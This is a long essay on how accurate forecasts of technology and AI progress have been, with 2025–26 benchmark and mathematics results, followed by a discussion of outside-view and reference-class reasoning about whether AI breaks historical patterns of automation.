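In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000, including pocket telephones and artificial moons to light large areas at night. The technology planner Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half of the predictions had come true on time. The share was about 80% for computers and communications and below 50% in every other field. Albright thought the computing predictions did better because computing depended on a few steady trends, such as the falling cost of chips.

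Shannon Fye and colleagues found something similar in 2013 with a larger and more varied collection of forecasts. Quantitative methods came closest to the right date, while expert judgement was better at identifying what would happen. Forecasters were about as likely to expect an event too early as too late. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, scored forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They rated the forecasts quite accurate overall, and those about information technology were again much more accurate than those about technology meant to have physical effects.

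All three teams had to decide what the forecasters had meant. Kahn and Wiener expected "widespread" use of nuclear reactors for power. In 2000, reactors produced about a sixth of the world's electricity, and judges could disagree about whether that counts as widespread. In 1958 the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. The first prediction came true 29 years late. The date for the second depends on which theorems count as important, and defensible dates are decades apart.

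One remedy is to name a judge in advance. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Anyone will be able to check the answer, but forecasters have to predict Bostrom's opinion as well as the technology.

The choice of forecasts affects the result even more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers what the site considers the loudest predictions about AI. By September the site had settled five and counted one as correct, the forecast of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses include Hinton's forecast about radiologists and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud forecasts tend to be extreme, so a low score was likely. Counting hits and misses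 also treats a prediction that comes true six months late the same as one that never comes true.

### Predictions of human-level AI

Simon also predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 2012, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were made. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and recent predictions were similar to ones that had already failed.

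This is good evidence that the experts of that period had no reliable method. It doesn't show that human-level AI was far off, because people who always predict it "in 20 years" will eventually be right. Armstrong and Sotala's collection also underrepresents people with no date in mind, because it consists of published statements and such people rarely publish a prediction.

Surveys avoid that problem by asking everyone the same question. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes polls from 2012 and 2013 in which the median estimate was even odds by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that ten years after those polls, the median AI researcher gave even odds by 2047. The populations and definitions differ, but unlike in the older predictions, the expected date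 did not become a year later with each year that passed.

However, researchers' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. For the automation of every occupation, the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the second date should not be 69 years later, even allowing for slow adoption. A company could not safely plan around either date.

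### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Tournaments held since 2022 provide better tests because the questions are precise and have deadlines. Some of the participants are *superforecasters*, people with the best records in earlier contests, which were mostly about geopolitics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that have been settled so far.

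Both groups underestimated AI. On four measures of progress, experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance of doing so by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured less than a thirtieth of what superforecasters had expected.

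EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in a study of about a million questions, events happened about as often as collective forecasts implied, though the forecasts were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

In a survey, 421 people who followed AI closely forecast its progress in 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

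| Question | Start of survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
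| Americans who name technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

These are good forecasts of test scores, considering how much most scores rose. The forecasters did much worse on revenue, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. But revenue also grew almost fivefold from the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion, while many forecasters had assumed it would double or triple. They also expected the public to worry much more than it did.

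A broader panel of experts was less accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the median expert expected AI to solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so this is weak evidence that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks. GPT-5.2 solved five of the problems, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

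Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most. Experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that many readers considered extreme, was among the most accurate forecasts. Events moved at 70% to 90% of its speed, but its revenue figure was too low. It had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

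Todd had argued in 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and he chose which forecasts to review, so his sample is not neutral. But he reports his own errors, and the institute's results for superforecasters and experts agree with his. A better reason for caution is that the results are related, so several wrong forecasts may reflect only one or two separate mistakes. New training methods raised scores in mathematics, programming and computer use at about the same time, and a forecaster who missed that development would have underestimated all three.

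Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would have no large effect on total output or employment by now. Company leaders promised driverless cars far too early, but those cars have to drive on public roads, whereas AI can score higher on a test without a regulator's permission or changes to how a company is organised.

### The surprise in mathematics

FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, is a set of very hard math problems whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, contains problems on the scale of research projects. When Epoch introduced Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6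 Astra* rounds the score to 98%.

Todd, who was more optimistic than most, predicted in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath as a whole by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

These problems had known answers, but AI went on to produce original mathematics too. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists examples. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample, found with Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture, about when certain algebraic transformations can be reversed. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize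 Problems, for each of which a foundation offered a million dollars in 2000. By October, Todd writes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

AI researchers had expected this to take decades. In December 2024, the median respondent in a large survey thought AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. The respondents had published at top AI conferences, so they knew the technology well (AI Impacts, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*).

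The experts surveyed in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy et al., 2025) did better. The median forecast among the 339 experts was a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% per year, so they considered such a result within about a year unlikely but not absurd. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter giving 30% or less.

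Many who gave high probabilities cited the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities tended to dismiss corporate announcements. A rival company solved the problem 20 months after his statement, so it was useful evidence even though he had an interest in being believed. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also predicted the progress in mathematics, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

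Some forecasters have since changed their minds. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027 because he expected a larger gap between hard exercises and new insights. He now calls that forecast "woefully off". de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, had written a year earlier that language models seemed poor at generating insights near the frontier of knowledge. He now says this is "clearly no longer the case", citing the open problems. Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that by November some experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as early as 2027. They may be right, but people can overcorrect after a bad surprise.

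### Solved problems and attempted problems

The list of solved problems does not show how often AI succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's objection that companies announce successes and not failures. A company that solves 300 problems may have attempted 400 or 40,000. Outsiders often don't know what the attempts cost, how much mathematicians guided them, or how much of a solution was already in the literature.

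To measure a success rate, they used 68 problems posed or collected by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom picked them from 652 candidates for their interest and difficulty. Working without human help and with a budget of $300 per problem, each AI had to write a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and the other four models solved none.

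This result is consistent with the famous proofs. One success is enough to show that AI can solve a Millennium problem, however many attempts failed first. But a mathematician deciding whether to give an AI a particular problem needs to know the success rate, which was very low for hard open problems at this price. $300 is little to spend on such a problem, and a company that spends millions on one may succeed where these runs failed. Future forecasters can measure the success rate again at the same budget to see how it changes.

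### Would a ruler have done better?

In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. The rules had an advantage, since many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

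Extrapolating a benchmark score requires choosing which quantity to extend. A sensible forecaster would extend the odds of success rather than the percentage, as for the Remote Labor Index. The FrontierMath score was 2% near the end of 2024 and 40.7% a year later, so the odds rose about 34-fold. Continuing at that rate for nine more months gives a score of about 90% in September 2026, close to the 94% that Todd reports.

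But in December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24%. If we start from that score, the odds only doubled during 2025, and the same method predicts about 55%. Both calculations use real scores from the same few weeks. A forecaster would have had to judge whether o3 was a one-off jump or part of a faster trend.

Todd faced the same choice. In early 2025 it was unclear whether progress would continue at the previous year's faster rate or return to the older one, and he often chose a figure halfway between the two. The faster trend continued. He also says he underestimated how quickly a low score can rise on such a curve, where going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

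Expert judgement is also useful for questions beyond the end of a data series. Extrapolating FrontierMath scores could not show whether a model that solved all the problems would produce new mathematics. Forecasters had to judge how similar the two tasks were, and most who tried thought them less similar than they turned out to be. This fits Fye's finding that experts are more useful for predicting what will happen than when, except that many experts doubted that models would produce new mathematics soon.

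### Whether mathematics is a special case

Mathematics suits learning systems unusually well because a computer can check formal proofs. An AI can make thousands of attempts, keep the correct ones and learn from them without waiting for human judgment. Someone who expects AI to progress more slowly in other fields can accept everything above and still argue that hospitals and law firms have no comparable automatic check on their work.

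There is some evidence for this. The AI agents whose two research papers were rejected had no score to improve. The leading model in one field also may not lead in another. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, uses an index that combines many tests into one scale. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The gaps are small, though, and computers can check much of software engineering too, so the comparison reflects the companies' priorities more than the limits of checking.

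Progress outside mathematics has also been faster than many people expected. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose steeply within about a year. Even forecasters who expected very fast progress greatly underestimated revenue. Revenue is evidence of usefulness because customers decide whether a product is worth paying for, but it is an imperfect measure because companies may pay for tools they later abandon.

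Forecasting itself is somewhere in between. Nobody can check a forecast when it is made, but events eventually show whether it was right, and a developer can test a system on thousands of past questions. De Neufville reports that in July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its benchmark. In August, such agents held five of the top ten places in a public forecasting contest. De Neufville works with a company that builds them, but the contest's scores don't depend on his opinion. A year earlier he had thought the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

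This suggests that AI can improve quickly where feedback is slow if there are enough old cases to learn from. Hospitals have millions of past scans with known outcomes, and insurers have old claims. A company deciding whether to merge with a particular rival has almost no comparable cases, and it will never learn what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

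## How much weight a historical record deserves

AI resembles earlier machines in some ways and not in others, so anyone who predicts its effects from automation in cockpits, control rooms and bank branches has to decide how much weight to give those cases. Psychologists have good advice on weighing past cases for people who plan textbooks and railways, but it is much less clear whether that advice holds for a new technology.

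### The outside view

In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school textbook about decision-making. After about a year he asked the members to write down how long the rest would take, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how long similar teams had taken from that stage. Fox recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, after the education ministry had lost interest.

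Fox had known about the other teams when he wrote his estimate, but he hadn't thought of them. Like his colleagues, he had taken the *inside view*, predicting from the details of the case at hand. Kahneman's question made him take the *outside view* and predict from the results of similar past cases. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect statistics from past cases.

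In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke but still defends the method. His team could not have foreseen the divorces, illnesses and quarrels with bureaucracies that delayed the book. The other teams had not foreseen their own troubles either, but the seven to ten years they took included the resulting delays. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives the same reason for basing budgets on past costs.

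Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large building projects, turned the outside view into a procedure called *reference class forecasting*. A planner collects similar finished projects, works out how their results were distributed and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reported that costs had exceeded forecasts by an average of 45% for railways, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads, and that cost forecasts had not improved in 70 years. He blamed honest optimism, but also promoters who understate costs to win approval. The British Department for Transport adopted his method in 2004. Its planners add a percentage to each budget that depends on how much risk of an overrun they accept:

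| Accepted risk of overrun | Added for roads | Added for rail |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The percentages for roads come from 172 finished projects. The first recorded use of the method was on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost about £320 million, including a 25% allowance for surprises. Reviewers applied the rail percentages to the same base cost of £255 million. They got £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget and £400 million for an 80% chance. The city eventually built one shortened line, which opened in 2014 and cost 42% more than the £545 million budgeted in 2008.

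This success may not carry over to AI. Flyvbjerg wrote that the outside view may miss outcomes without precedent, and that a suitable reference class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. According to *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018), the method does not apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs. The two views disagree about whether AI is radically different. The method also corrects for people's optimism about their own projects, whereas most outside forecasters of AI have recently expected too little of it.

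### Choosing the class

Every forecast based on past cases faces the *reference class problem*. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. Hájek, a philosopher at the Australian National University, argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem arises in some form under every major theory of probability. Treating a probability as a personal degree of belief does not avoid it, because we still have to decide which past cases should inform that belief.

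A forecaster's estimate of the chance that a machine will eliminate an occupation depends on which past occupations the forecaster counts. The economist James Bessen found that, of the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, automation had eliminated only one, lift operator, by 2010. A forecaster who counts all of them will put the chance at less than half a percent over 60 years. Another might count only jobs that consisted almost entirely of one task for which engineers then built a good machine. That class includes lift operators, lamplighters, the telephone operators who connected local calls, and the people called "computers" who did calculations by hand, and nearly all of those jobs are gone.

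A translator in 2026 belongs to the first class and arguably to the second. The second is closer to the translator's situation, but hindsight has probably shaped it, since people less easily recall jobs of this kind that survived. Flyvbjerg wants a class broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison. With hundreds of finished roads and railways, he could test whether two types of project differ in their overruns, but there have been too few general-purpose technologies for a similar test.

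### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known argument about using the past to predict AI took place in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson is the economist who later tested for an automation revolution with Scholl, and Yudkowsky is a writer and researcher who had warned for years about AI that improves itself. They had disagreed about the outside view since at least 2005, when Hanson argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a mailing-list exchange, that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. Yudkowsky thought the term applied only if someone could look up what happened "the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing".

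Hanson divided the past into eras of steady growth, with a sudden change of speed between them:

| What was growing | Start of the era | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | about 550 million years ago | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | about 2 million years ago | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | about 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industrial economy | about 1730 | now about 15 years |

From each row to the next, growth became roughly 150, 270 and 57 times as fast. If the next change is of similar size, the world economy will double every three weeks to three months. Hanson estimated a week to a month. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the change within a century or so. An outside view can therefore predict an enormous break in growth if the chosen record contains breaks.

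Hanson distrusted more detailed stories about AI because errors accumulate with each step of the reasoning. He argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar subjects, where they can find out whether the theories work, before applying them to distant ones.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Weak Inside View*, replied that the right forecasting method depends on the problem. Engineers who understand every part of a moon rocket can calculate its path before one has ever flown. Past results are the better guide for a kitchen renovation or a student's essay. He thought that neither method works well when the causes change, and that a forecaster can then only reason about the new causes and draw rough conclusions where the arguments strongly favor one side.

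Yudkowsky's main example was Moore's law. All the data on it come from engineers whose brains ran at the same speed. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, progress should speed up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he worked through a deliberately naive version of this argument. The first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months. The researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes nine months, the one after that four and a half, and speeds become infinite after 36 months. He didn't believe that result, but he was confident that progress would speed up.

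Yudkowsky complained that everyone who took the outside view of AI chose a different reference class. Hanson compared the arrival of powerful AI to the invention of farming, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended Moore's law, and a commenter on another blog put the whole idea among prophecies of a new world, none of which had come true. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky (2010) called this "reference class tennis" and added his own comparison, the origin of life. He accepted the outside view for students' homework because the next essay resembles the earlier ones as much as they resemble each other, but farming, industry and self-improving AI are not alike in that way.

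Hanson answered in the comments that he had made many other arguments, and that inside and outside views lie on a continuum. He cared about how well people had tested the concepts they were using. He had also expressed a lot of doubt about his growth series, giving it a chance of between a quarter and a half of not continuing, though his opponent accused him of trying to end the conversation.

Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted well how AI would develop. Hanson guessed in 2008 that computer emulations of human brains would come first, and later estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). Yudkowsky expected programmers to build human-level AI from deep insights. He also took seriously the possibility that a single system would jump from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, which Hanson considered less than 1% likely.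 Instead, several rival companies have improved neural networks over many years by training them on vast amounts of data. Yudkowsky's rough prediction that research would speed up once machines did more of it has held up best so far. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled is some evidence for it, though the estimate is uncertain.

### One name for several methods

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, blamed part of such disputes on the term itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team that wrote *AI 2027*, had noticed people using "outside view" for all of these:

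- counting how often something happened in similar cases
- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts or markets
- doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction

He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term "outside view" involved a reference class. The experiments that support the outside view tested reference classes, so they don't justify rejecting a forecast because it sounds weird. The methods grouped under the term also differ in accuracy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, extending a trend did better than most individual forecasters. People who deferred to AI researchers about famous mathematical problems would have been off by decades.

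Kokotajlo wanted people to stop using the term "outside view" and name the method they meant. One reviewer thought this too strict, since people also misuse "truth" and "capitalism" and nobody proposes giving those words up. Another reader kept both "outside view" and "inside view" because the difference between looking for patterns and looking for mechanisms seemed real. But Kokotajlo's advice is useful in the dispute about automation, because "history shows that people keep a role" might refer to a count of cases, an extended trend or an analogy with one favourite machine. Of these, only a count lets us calculate how much weight the record deserves.

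### Forty cases that count as two

Suppose we have 40 earlier technologies, all of which left people with a role, roughly as Mindell claimed for his examples. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised a rule for such a record. If a pattern has failed *m* times in *n* independent cases, and we had no idea beforehand how often it would fail, the chance that it fails next time is

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

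With 40 cases and no failures, this is 1 in 42, or 2.4%.

The rule treats each case as fresh evidence. But if the 40 machines all used similar computers, or all worked where removing the operator would have saved little money, one shared reason may explain most of the results. Survey statisticians have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household give similar answers. If the average correlation between cases is *ρ*, then *n* cases are worth about

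*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 40 cases count as 40/20.5, or about two. Laplace's rule then gives 1/(1.95 + 2), or about 25%. Putting one formula into the other is only an approximation, but it shows how much depends on whether the cases are alike. Collecting more of the same kind would hardly help. At this correlation, even a million cases would count as two.

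We also have evidence about AI itself. By Bayes' rule, we multiply the odds of a break by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a break is coming than if it isn't. For example, an automatic reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. Someone might give such a finding an 80% chance if people are about to lose their supervising role and a 20% chance otherwise, which gives a likelihood ratio of four. Odds of 1 to 41 then become 4 to 41, a probability of about 9%.

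| Correlation between cases | Worth in independent cases | Chance of a break from the record alone | After evidence four times likelier under a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 2.4% | 9% |
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 10% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 25% | 58% |

Two people can therefore agree on all 40 cases and the new evidence but still disagree about whether a break is more likely than not.

Most of the inputs are judgements. Nobody has measured the correlation between Apollo and a research submarine, and the likelihood ratio of four came from two guesses. Laplace's starting assumption, that every rate of failure was equally likely, is also a choice. The count depends on which cases we include. If we add lifts and driverless trains to the 40 cases and call both failures of the pattern, the first figure in the table rises from 2.4% to 6.8% (3/44).

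It is also easy to count the same fact twice. Someone might decide that the old cases are a poor guide because AI can learn tasks from examples, ignore most of those cases, and then multiply the odds by four for the same reason.

### Looking for the cause

Laplace knew that counting how often something has happened is a poor substitute for understanding why it happens. In 1814 he applied his rule to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what produces day and night.

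We can treat the regularities of automation the same way, by asking what produced each one and whether the new technology removes that cause. Yudkowsky took the idea from a 1976 paper by the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some thought a government could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. But the pattern depended on people expecting inflation to stay moderate. Once governments let it rise, employers and workers began to expect high inflation, and the pattern no longer held. Lucas concluded that a forecast of a change's effects should rest on causes that the change will not alter.

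People kept some tasks because machines were limited. As Bainbridge identified, a designer had to specify each task before a machine could do it. Learning systems remove much of that cause, so a long record of people keeping such tasks deserves little weight. In chess, people helped engines play better while they could still find the engines' weaknesses, but we could have learned little from fifty years of weaker machines about when that would end. Learning systems need examples or scores, which may also leave some tasks to people, but this cause is newer and has a much shorter record.

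AI does not remove the limits of human attention, so the old vigilance experiments are still good evidence about anyone who supervises AI. We can't use them to predict whether companies will keep human supervisors.

It is harder to decide how much weight history deserves on law and liability, because AI does not remove the rules and does not guarantee that they will last. The way legislators, insurers and courts behaved when someone offered them a cheaper way to do a protected job is a better guide here than the record of machines. For example, the flight engineer's seat disappeared from new airliners soon after a US task force accepted two-person crews. A rule can protect a job for years and then stop quite suddenly, so years without change are weak evidence about the next one.

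Most historical patterns have more than one cause. Four causes kept radiologists in work, and better AI entirely removes only one of them, the narrowness of the software. Finding one cause that AI removes is a reason to trust the record less, but it is still necessary to check whether the remaining causes are strong enough to sustain the pattern.

### Stories invented afterwards

Hanson's complaint about new theories applies to this test too. A clever person can find a cause for anything once they know the result. In 2026 we can easily explain that taxis lost their drivers because the trips are alike and wages are a large part of the cost, but few people gave that explanation in 2015.

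An explanation deserves more trust if it also fits cases that nobody used to construct it, as this one fits lifts and driverless trains. It should also predict something that hasn't happened yet. This one predicts that lorries repeating the same motorway route will become driverless well before ambulances do, and a fleet of driverless ambulances would count heavily against it.

Causal arguments can predict when a historical pattern will break down. Lucas wrote after inflation and unemployment had already risen together, but the economists Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had predicted in the late 1960s that the old pattern, in which one fell as the other rose, would fail if governments tried to exploit it. They reasoned from what workers and employers would come to expect. Someone who relied only on the historical pattern would have had no warning.

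### "This time is different"

Enthusiasts for every earlier technology also had a reason why the old record did not apply to theirs. Woods's timeline of broken promises has many examples, and managers of ordinary projects think the same way. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 projects to rate their project's uniqueness from one to ten. The more unique managers thought their project was, the worse it tended to perform. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025), which drew on more than 1,300 IT projects, found no correlation between how unique managers thought a project was and how unique it actually was. If managers gave their ratings after a project had started, some may have called it unique to excuse its troubles, but that would not make their opinion any more informative.

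If enthusiasts announce a break with the past whether or not one is coming, the announcement has a likelihood ratio of one and doesn't change the odds. Evidence that earlier enthusiasts could not have produced, such as cars that drive millions of miles without a driver, can change them. Flyvbjerg's team also suggests that managers who can find no comparable project should divide theirs into parts that do have precedents. For AI, this could mean using one record for human attention and another for changes in the law, instead of looking for a single technology that resembles AI as a whole.

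The standard warning against dismissing the historical record comes from finance. *This Time Is Different* (2009), by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, covers eight centuries of financial crises in 66 countries. Before many of these crises, investors and officials argued that the old rules of valuation no longer applied. In the United States before 2008, they pointed to better central banking and new financial products that were supposed to spread risk.

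The book's warning about financial crises is strong because their cause stayed the same. Banks and governments borrowed heavily, often for short periods, and depended on lenders' confidence, which could vanish within days. New financial products partly hid that dependence but did not remove it. Someone who had asked in 2006 whether these products removed the cause of earlier crises could have reached the right answer without counting any crises. The book is weaker evidence about claims of novelty in general, because it collects only crises and so leaves out any occasion when someone said "this time is different" and was right.

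An effort can succeed even if every similar effort before it failed. In 1967 the World Health Organization intensified its campaign to eradicate smallpox. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever and yaws had failed, and the one against malaria was failing. Counting all four as failures, Laplace's rule gives a fifth campaign a 1 in 6 chance of success. But smallpox infected only people, whereas yellow fever had survived because it also lives in monkeys. Smallpox also caused a rash that made cases easy to find, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protected people for years. These differences removed the main causes of the earlier failures, and doctors knew about them before the campaign began. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

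Polio seemed the obvious next candidate, since it too persists only in people and has a good vaccine. In 1988 the same organization set out to eradicate it by 2000. But most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers cannot find cases as they did with smallpox, and the virus was still circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan in 2025.
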